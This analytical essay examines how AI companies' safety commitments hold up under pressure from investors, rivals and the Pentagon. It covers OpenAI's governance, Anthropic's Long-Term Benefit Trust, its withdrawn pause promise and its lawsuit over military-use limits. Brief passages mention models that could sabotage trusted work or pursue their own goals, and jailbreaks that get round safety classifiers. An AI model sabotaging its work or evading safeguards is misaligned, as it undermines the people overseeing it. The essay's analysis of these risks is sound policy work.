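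OpenAI declared a duty to humanity, but most members of the public have no right to sue over it. Musk could bring his lawsuit because he was a donor, and he had his own commercial reasons for wanting OpenAI to lose.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic took outside investment from the beginning, so it needed another way to give some control to people without a financial interest. In September 2023 it described its solution, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's five trustees have no stake in the company's profits, but they hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors they elect was to rise in stages to a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their successors.

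The trust can replace directors, who can then replace the chief executive, but it cannot itself stop a model. This process is slow, so it suits a long disagreement better than a decision about next week's launch. The trust's first choices for the board were Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both had extensive business experience, but neither specialized in AI safety.

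The main doubt is who can overrule the trustees. Anthropic said that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. It defended this as a precaution in case the experimental arrangement went wrong. Zach Stein-Perlman, who also assessed OpenAI's framework, objected in 2024 that Anthropic had not published the size of the majority, so outsiders could not tell whether a few large investors would be enough. If shareholders can remove the trust's powers when it threatens their profits, the trust protects the mission mainly in disputes they don't care much about.

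The trust also faces the problem that defeated OpenAI's board. If its directors dismissed a popular chief executive, Anthropic's researchers could leave for a competitor that would pay them well. No conflict of this kind has become public. Outsiders can learn little about the trust's strength from Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause, since the trustees may have agreed with that decision.

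### Staff as enforcers

Employees see more of a company's work than any committee does, and the company cannot build models without them. But those who care most about a code often protest by leaving. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". By that August, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

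A public resignation warns outsiders, but it also removes someone who might have objected to the next breach. After several such departures, the remaining employees are likely to be more comfortable with management's decisions, and a later manager may meet less resistance even if the rules have not changed.

OpenAI had also made such warnings expensive for employees who left. Kahn reports that they had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or even mention the agreement. Those who refused, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders, refused to sign although he expected to forfeit most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he had not known about them and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares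 and would correct the agreements.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to abandon agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, and to let staff report dangers anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked for protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed.

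OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows any employee to report a suspected violation internally. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy provided for anonymous reports to the executive responsible for the policy, and promised not to use non-disparagement terms to keep staff from raising safety concerns in public. Internal channels work well for mistakes that managers would want to correct. They are much weaker, and whistleblower laws matter most, when senior managers have chosen to break the rule, because the report goes to people who work for those managers.

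### Do enforcers need investors and staff on their side?

These cases seem to show that people inside a company can enforce its code only while investors and employees also benefit from it. OpenAI's directors had all the legal power they needed but still lost to people whose wealth depended on the company. The Superalignment team lost the competition for chips to teams building products. But the Safety and Security Committee got its two delays without an argument, perhaps because a disastrous release would also hurt investors, and they could tolerate a delay.

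People inside a company sometimes act against their financial interest, as Kokotajlo did. OpenAI's outside directors owned no shares when they dismissed Altman, and Google's petitioners did not stand to make money from a different council. But the companies gave up little in the cases where internal enforcement succeeded. Google gave up an advisory body that had never met, and OpenAI gave up a contract term it said it had never used. No internal enforcer in these cases is known to have made a company give up a large profit against the wishes of its investors and most of its staff.

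The attorneys general, who were outside the company, are a partial exception. They obtained their conditions because OpenAI's investors wanted the restructuring and needed the attorneys general to consent to it. Now that the restructuring is complete, investors have less to gain from the conditions, so compliance will depend more on whether the states are willing to enforce them.

The type of power may matter as much as who benefits. A board that dismisses a chief executive needs hundreds of employees to accept a successor. A committee that refuses to approve a release needs much less cooperation, because the model stays unreleased unless somebody defies the refusal. Employees can still threaten to resign over a blocked release, but they are less likely to do so over a month's delay than over losing a leader they trust. If OpenAI's committee has the information and independence to use its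 veto, it may enforce more than the 2023 board could, despite having less formal power.

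## Pressure from rivals: Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before ever having to pause, because it expected less careful rivals to take the lead if it paused. The company's board approved a new text, so nobody had to defy a committee or hide a breach.

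### The promise and its exceptions

The Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic described both levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, because it was hard to say what models several generations away would need. It promised to define the tests for each level by the time it built a model at the level below.

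In the policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards were late. The first version allowed one narrow exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, quotes it as applying in an "extreme emergency". One example was a case where a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI would help in the defence.

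Version 2, from October 2024, replaced this with a broader clause about competitors. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The other developer no longer had to be close to malicious, only careless. The clause was in a footnote, while the pause commitment remained in the main text.

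With version 2, Anthropic also admitted some small lapses in its first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Few companies publish lapses this small, and Anthropic judged the risk minimal. But it responded partly by relaxing the deadline it had missed, extending the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In March 2025 it also dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance.

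### What the promise achieved

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The fullest account of how the policy led to this comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the general idea behind it in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite of it. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that to block help with chemical and biological weapons, engineers needed good classifiers and had to run them cheaply inside the company's products. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling the model applied the same rules. Karnofsky thinks that without a published requirement, only some teams would have prioritized this work, and the protection would have been weak.

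Anthropic also published a report on these safeguards. Afterwards, when someone proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Karnofsky's praise is fairly credible, because he was arguing for replacing the policy that produced these results. He is unsure whether the results were worth all the effort.

The record on security is weaker. On 14 May 2025, shortly before activating ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to the security standard. The standard already did not require protection against theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the amendment extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model. It said that a jailbreak, a trick that gets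 round a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than a theft, and that few employees could steal a model.

The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it in the month it had to meet the standard, when it presumably knew which model would pass under the new wording. Karnofsky says some people had understood ASL-3 to mean that even technical staff with authorised access could not steal the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. He thinks Anthropic would probably have met the lower standard without one of its main new security measures, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems.

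### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Models that help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
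| Models that help expert teams make new and worse weapons | Apply ASL-3 safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security against theft by states |
| Models that could sabotage work they are trusted with | Report on their abilities, their behaviour and how staff monitor them | A strong argument that they won't make a later catastrophe much more likely |
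| Models that automate AI research | Carry out security projects, keep central logs of AI development, test models' behaviour and publish the findings with outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious employees and the models themselves |

Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards but dropped its promise to add stronger ones before going further. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy had presented some of the industry recommendations, including security against theft by states, as Anthropic's own duties.

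In return, Anthropic added two kinds of document. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic must say whether the benefits justify the risks. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals' models already make possible, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The second document, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on but describes as "not hard commitments".

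Anthropic had to get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a "highly capable" model and the public version left out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. A model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic's own officers, board or trust would decide whether the public version left out too much.

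Version 3.0 also still promises a delay in some circumstances, all involving highly capable models. The table compares versions 2 and 3.0 in the case where a model reaches a capability threshold before the safeguards are ready.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| They are clearly far behind | Pause | Delay |
| They are close and clearly careful | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
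| They are close and clearly careless | May lower its safeguards | No duty to delay |
| They are close, but their safeguards are uncertain | Pause | No duty to delay |

The bottom row probably describes the most common situation, since companies know little about each other's safeguards. Anthropic used to need evidence that a rival was careless before it could relax, but now it has to wait only if it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. The new policy does not require Anthropic to delay models that help expert teams make new weapons but cannot automate research.

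### Later amendments

Anthropic amended the new policy four times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, stated explicitly that the company could pause even when the policy did not require it. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, which commits it to very little. Version 3.2 constrained the company more, because it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new weapons. A model now meets it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

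The July version tightened one disclosure rule and loosened another. Anthropic must now disclose each omission from a public Risk Report. But it has to show the complete report to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance, because the company had grown and some of the information was highly sensitive. Version 3.0 had relied on a large number of employees to object if the public version hid too much.

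Anthropic also revised the threshold for automated AI research twice. A model now crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

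This second test can miss a large effect. If a shortage of chips would have cut the yearly gain from 9 times to 3, and AI tools bring it back to 9, the tools have doubled the speed of progress. But the overall pace is no faster than before, so the test isn't met. Anthropic chose this deliberately because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may continue without accelerating. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

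### Would a pause only help careless rivals?

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company stops while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models. Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. In the two-company game described earlier, such a rival breaks the rule whatever Anthropic does, so Anthropic only loses by keeping it.

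The argument is strong if the rivals are close and less careful than Anthropic. But Anthropic is judging its own carefulness, as its rivals judge theirs. If a rival is always close behind, the argument never justifies stopping, however dangerous the models are, and it may become more persuasive as the danger grows. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can describe them well enough in advance to make a binding rule.

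Karnofsky also rejects the hope that a pause would prompt governments to act. Anthropic's experience with biological risks had made him sceptical. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial had not settled the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. He expects that a company pausing on such evidence would look alarmist. This is plausible for a first pause, but it was untested because no company had tried one.

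Nine months later, Anthropic took a milder step. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers need to slow down. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

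The share price suggests that investors did not expect this restraint to ruin the company, though prices move for many reasons. A pause in releases also sets a company back less than the pause Anthropic promised in 2023, which covered training as well, because a company that keeps training can preserve much of its technical lead. The episode therefore weakens the claim that a leading company can't hold anything back and stay competitive, but it did not test the long halt that Karnofsky feared.

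### Safeguards beyond one company's reach

Anthropic's second argument is that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. It cites the research organisation RAND, which ranks the security of model weights in levels. The top level, SL5, is meant to stop priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND says this level is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

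The standard that Anthropic moved from its own duties to its industry recommendations was roughly SL4, one level below SL5, and SL4 could be achievable even if SL5 is not. In a more careful version of the argument, Karnofsky says that Anthropic could not protect its weights against state-backed attackers by the time its leaders thought it might need to, in about two years, without either pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so much that the effect would be similar.

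He may well be right about the engineering. But the old policy required Anthropic only to wait until it had built the safeguards, with no deadline for building them. Waiting is always possible, though expensive. If the safeguards are hard to build, then a pause would be long, but whether a long pause would be a mistake still depends on the argument about rivals.

### The reward for not declaring a threshold

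Karnofsky argues that the old policy made honest assessment harder, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have stopped Anthropic's development. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He felt this pressure himself, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions.

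Uncertain evidence makes this pressure worse. Suppose tests leave managers 50% sure that a model has crossed a threshold. If declaring this means spending $50 million on extra safeguards, they can afford to be cautious. If it means stopping development for two years and losing $10 billion, they are likely to find the same tests less convincing. Anthropic's conduct fits this pattern. In May 2025, when the safeguards were affordable, it activated them without being sure they were needed.

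One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold.

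Karnofsky's description of the incentive is convincing, although none of this shows that Anthropic slanted its findings. He proposes making the consequences milder so that a Risk Report can describe the danger frankly. Anthropic could instead have kept the consequences and left the decision to an outside auditor. That would have been difficult, because few outside groups have the necessary expertise, and Karnofsky calls outside review high-stakes and experimental. But the trust's new power to demand a review is a small step in that direction, and Anthropic could have taken it without giving up its promise to pause.

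Anthropic also still has an incentive to avoid declaring a model highly capable, because doing so can lead to compulsory outside review or a delay, and it still defines the term. Its two revisions of the definition may be honest attempts to describe something hard to measure, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether they are.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic's policy had always allowed amendments, and the company followed its own procedure for making them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the company was not making "any kind of U-turn". Karnofsky says he always regarded the original policy as a first draft, and he objects to critics who treat any loosening as dishonourable.

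Critics reply that Anthropic's staff had described the policy very differently. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* presents the evidence. When someone complained that the 2023 policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since explained that he meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them.

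Some of those responsible have conceded much of the complaint. Karnofsky writes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause even if its rivals did not, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Drake Thomas, another employee, says that the early text and many colleagues' statements made the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement, including his own. He also accepts that the policy helped recruit people worried about safety.

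Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change early instead of quietly rewriting a rule before a launch, and he does not say that it should pause merely because it once said it would. But he thinks it broke promises that others had relied on and should lose trust as a result. Habryka similarly considers the old policy unworkable and its withdrawal correct, but wants the company to answer for having published it.

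Going by the wording alone, it is too strong to say Anthropic "broke" its promise, because it openly withdrew the commitment before it had to act on it. There is much better evidence that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, since its own employees admit this. The difference hardly matters to someone who took a job there because of the pause commitment, since Anthropic had already benefited from that person's trust and kept the benefit when it withdrew the commitment.

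Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk and a long-standing critic of AI companies, says he never believed the policy. As far as he can recall, whenever an AI company promises to do something safe and expensive later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due". He allows one exception, for Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Anthropic's pause commitment fits this pattern, except that the company withdrew it before it had to pause. The ASL-3 safeguards, which took real work, are a partial counterexample. Anthropic itself calls their cost reasonable, so they show that the company would accept a moderate burden, but not what it would have done about a very large one.

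### A mixed verdict from GovAI

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or formally kept it and used the competitor clause when the time came to pause. The second option would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer that Anthropic dropped the promise and explained why. They also value the Risk Reports, because no other leading developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

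They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the withdrawal but not the new reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain level. They argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation.

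Evidence can partly settle whether public goals can replace a threatened pause, and a little is now available. Karnofsky expected that embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews would be enough to make staff pursue the Roadmap. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched the ambitious security projects it had promised. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met another goal in October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to search for jailbreaks of its biological-weapons classifiers, and judged the system against what outsiders had found in its reward programmes between April and September.

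Anthropic had set that goal with only "moderate confidence", so this was a real achievement, though the company graded itself and had chosen goals it thought it could reach. Meeting them shows that staff take the Roadmap seriously, but not that the safeguards are keeping up with the models, which the pause commitment was supposed to guarantee.

### Which goals the old policy had stopped serving

In 2026 the old policy was still serving two of Anthropic's goals, internal discipline and influence on rivals, some of which had built similar classifiers. But it had stopped helping with the next level of safeguards. Karnofsky says the ASL-4 requirements seemed so far out of reach that staff could either try approaches unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope for more time. The thresholds had also produced little agreement about danger, and the government help Anthropic had hoped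 for had not arrived.

The effect on legislation is more disputed. Several laws now require safety frameworks, but Karnofsky sees nothing close to a law requiring particular ambitious safeguards or a pause. He also notes that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz argues that, if so, a company that stops promising to pause makes it harder for a legislature to require pauses of everyone. Karnofsky could answer that the promise was never an existing practice for a law to copy, because nobody expected it to be kept.

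Karnofsky also says that a voluntary pause was never a main goal of such policies. If so, Anthropic gave up a promise that many readers valued more than its writers did. The public has lost a rule that required the company to wait when it was unsure about its rivals. In its place, the public has a fuller account of the risks and a list of what every developer would have to do to keep them low. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow that list alone. Karnofsky accepts the conclusion that regulators might draw from this: "We can't leave this up to the companies."

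## Pressure from a powerful customer: codes on military use

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, its chief executive met Pete Hegseth, the head of the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Hegseth wanted the company to drop two more rules, which limited how the military could use Claude. Google and OpenAI had also published limits on military use and had dealt with the department. Google deleted its limits, OpenAI loosened its own, and Anthropic refused to drop the two rules and went to court.

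### Google's list of forbidden uses

Google supplied some of the software for Project Maven, a drone-footage project that the Pentagon started in 2017. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen later resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract, and published its AI principles within a week.

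The principles listed four kinds of technology that Google would not pursue:

- AI likely to cause overall harm.
- Weapons, or other technology whose principal purpose is to injure people.
- Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.
- Technology whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

This list was more definite than most principles, since a contract to build a missile guidance system would plainly have breached it. But it might have allowed Project Maven, because Google could have argued that the principal purpose of software that labels vehicles in video is to analyse images, even if an officer later uses the labels to choose a target. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, also wrote that the company would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

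In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might have lost anyway. In 2022 it won a share of the replacement contract alongside three rivals. The principles had calmed Google's staff, but the military still got its software, as Project Maven continued without Google and Palantir became one of its main suppliers.

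Google deleted the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead in AI development". In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also says that a project's likely benefits should substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks, a balance it judges for itself. The explanation is a reasonable argument for doing more military work but a poor one for deleting the rule on surveillance, which had excluded only surveillance that violated accepted norms.

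Five months later Google received a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and in December 2025 its Gemini model was the first on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform for its staff. By then Google's employees seemed to have less influence. In 2024 the company had dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Managers had been much more anxious to keep the employees who signed a protest letter in 2018, though the two protests are not quite comparable because occupying an office is more disruptive.

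### OpenAI's change from a ban to a set of limits

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then removed that phrase but kept a rule against using its services to harm people or to develop or use weapons. It said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with a Pentagon research agency, fitted its mission.

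The old rule was easier to apply because knowing who the customer was usually settled the matter. Under the new one, somebody has to judge each use. For example, a model that schedules fuel deliveries for a bomber squadron doesn't fire anything, but the squadron could not fly without the fuel. OpenAI later worked with the weapons company Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

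Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reports that OpenAI made a further deal with the Pentagon, covering classified systems, hours after the government punished Anthropic in February 2026. OpenAI says the Pentagon still may not use its models to conduct mass surveillance within the United States, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as assigning people social credit scores.

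The extracts OpenAI published are less strict than this summary. They allow use for "all lawful purposes" and bar the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes to them could not remove the limits. After criticism, it added within days that the military must not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. This wording may still let the military analyze Americans' data that it collected while looking for something else. Sam Altman admitted that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

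In a leaked memo to his staff, Dario Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the customer. OpenAI's arrangement may be stronger than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI says it runs the models on its own cloud systems, controls the safety software and keeps security-cleared employees involved, which might let it notice or block a forbidden use. Anthropic had only a contract. Outsiders cannot compare the two properly because OpenAI has not published its whole agreement.

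### The two uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account of Anthropic's dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for them was looser than its policy for ordinary customers and already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

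That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the final decision. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons, a judgement that could change as models improve. On surveillance, Amodei argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible.

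Suppose an analyst needs two hours to compile a file on one person from records the government may lawfully hold. A thousand analysts could compile about a million files a year. A model could compile files on the whole population without anyone collecting new records, so a rule that permits each search may permit something its drafters never considered.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or stop a model that the Pentagon had installed. A breach was therefore unlikely to be discovered, and it was the customer who had to comply. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, the public would have been relying mostly on its word.

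At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin noted that the threats contradicted each other, since the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

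Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some agencies had six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating with Amodei, sent him new draft language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

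### How a government can raise the price of refusal

An ordinary customer can punish a supplier only by buying less, while a government can also take measures that affect the supplier's other customers. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, but the company forecast that the government's measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Most of that loss would come from the effect on other customers.

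A company's ability to keep a code that displeases the government depends partly on the courts. In the earlier example, being trusted was worth $1.8 billion to a company if any breach was certain to come out. Such a company would not give up its rule to save a $200 million contract. If refusing also brought government measures that cost it another $2.8 billion, it would give in, because refusing would cost $3 billion in total. But if it thought there was an even chance that a court would cancel those measures, the expected cost would fall to $1.6 billion, and it would refuse again.

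Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Congress had assigned cases under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped the government from enforcing its measures while the California case continued. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as Fortune's *U.S. judge blocks Pentagon’s ‘Orwellian notion’* (2026) reports.

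In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and should have heard the company before punishing it. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the first statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system. Anthropic lost a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a case summary in a database of civil rights litigation, records that Lin cancelled the designation under the first statute, the ban on contractors, and the steps other agencies had taken to follow Trump's order.

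### The D.C. Circuit's opposite ruling

The appeals court was less sympathetic to Anthropic. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court declined to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the needs of a military at war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

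Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the second statute, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority held that the person need not have a bad motive, since what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute in her case, so the two rulings need not conflict on the definition of a supply-chain risk.

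The two courts are harder to reconcile on why the government acted. Lin found that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them in public. She pointed out that the limits had been in place for two years without complaint, and that nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute reached the press. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Both motives were probably present. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court's finding, since he threatened the designation if the company refused that term. The ban on all business with contractors supports Lin's, because it went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to remove Claude from its own systems.

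The difference matters to other companies with codes because Lin's ruling protects a company that argues publicly for its limits, while under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, insisting on those limits in a contract can contribute to a finding that the company is a security risk. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing and risking the label.

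On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's injunction was still open in October. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but it cannot forbid its contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work.

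### What each company gained and lost

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in late 2026 | General principles, no list of forbidden uses | Three stated limits in a contract for "all lawful purposes" | Two forbidden uses |
| Military business | Gave up Maven in 2018, later won new contracts | Contract in 2025, classified work in 2026 | Agreement in 2025, exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain in 2026 |
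| Staff | Mass protest in 2018, dismissals after a different protest in 2024 | At least one senior resignation in 2026 | No known protest against the refusal |
| Consumers | No clear effect | A brief rise in people deleting ChatGPT | A rise in downloads of Claude |
| Courts | No known lawsuit over its limits | No known lawsuit over its limits | One case won and one lost, neither finally settled |

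Anthropic's losses are hard to measure. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation has already cost it billions, but the evidence before Lin was a forecast of what would happen if the measures took full effect. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that its federal contracts had not yet ended. Lin attributed this to her injunction.

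Anthropic also benefited from its refusal. In the days that followed, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the number of people uninstalling ChatGPT in the United States nearly quadrupled in a day. Some consumers clearly noticed the dispute, but these jumps don't show that they changed their habits for long. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned over the Pentagon agreement, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The refusal may therefore have helped Anthropic recruit, though no figures are available.

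Anthropic's product mattered at least as much as its reputation. Lin's judgment records that in April, while the designation was still in dispute, the White House discussed cooperation on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities. According to press reports, the National Security Agency and NASA began using it. A supplier can refuse the government more when its product is badly wanted and hard to replace. The Pentagon was trying to make Anthropic replaceable. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems.

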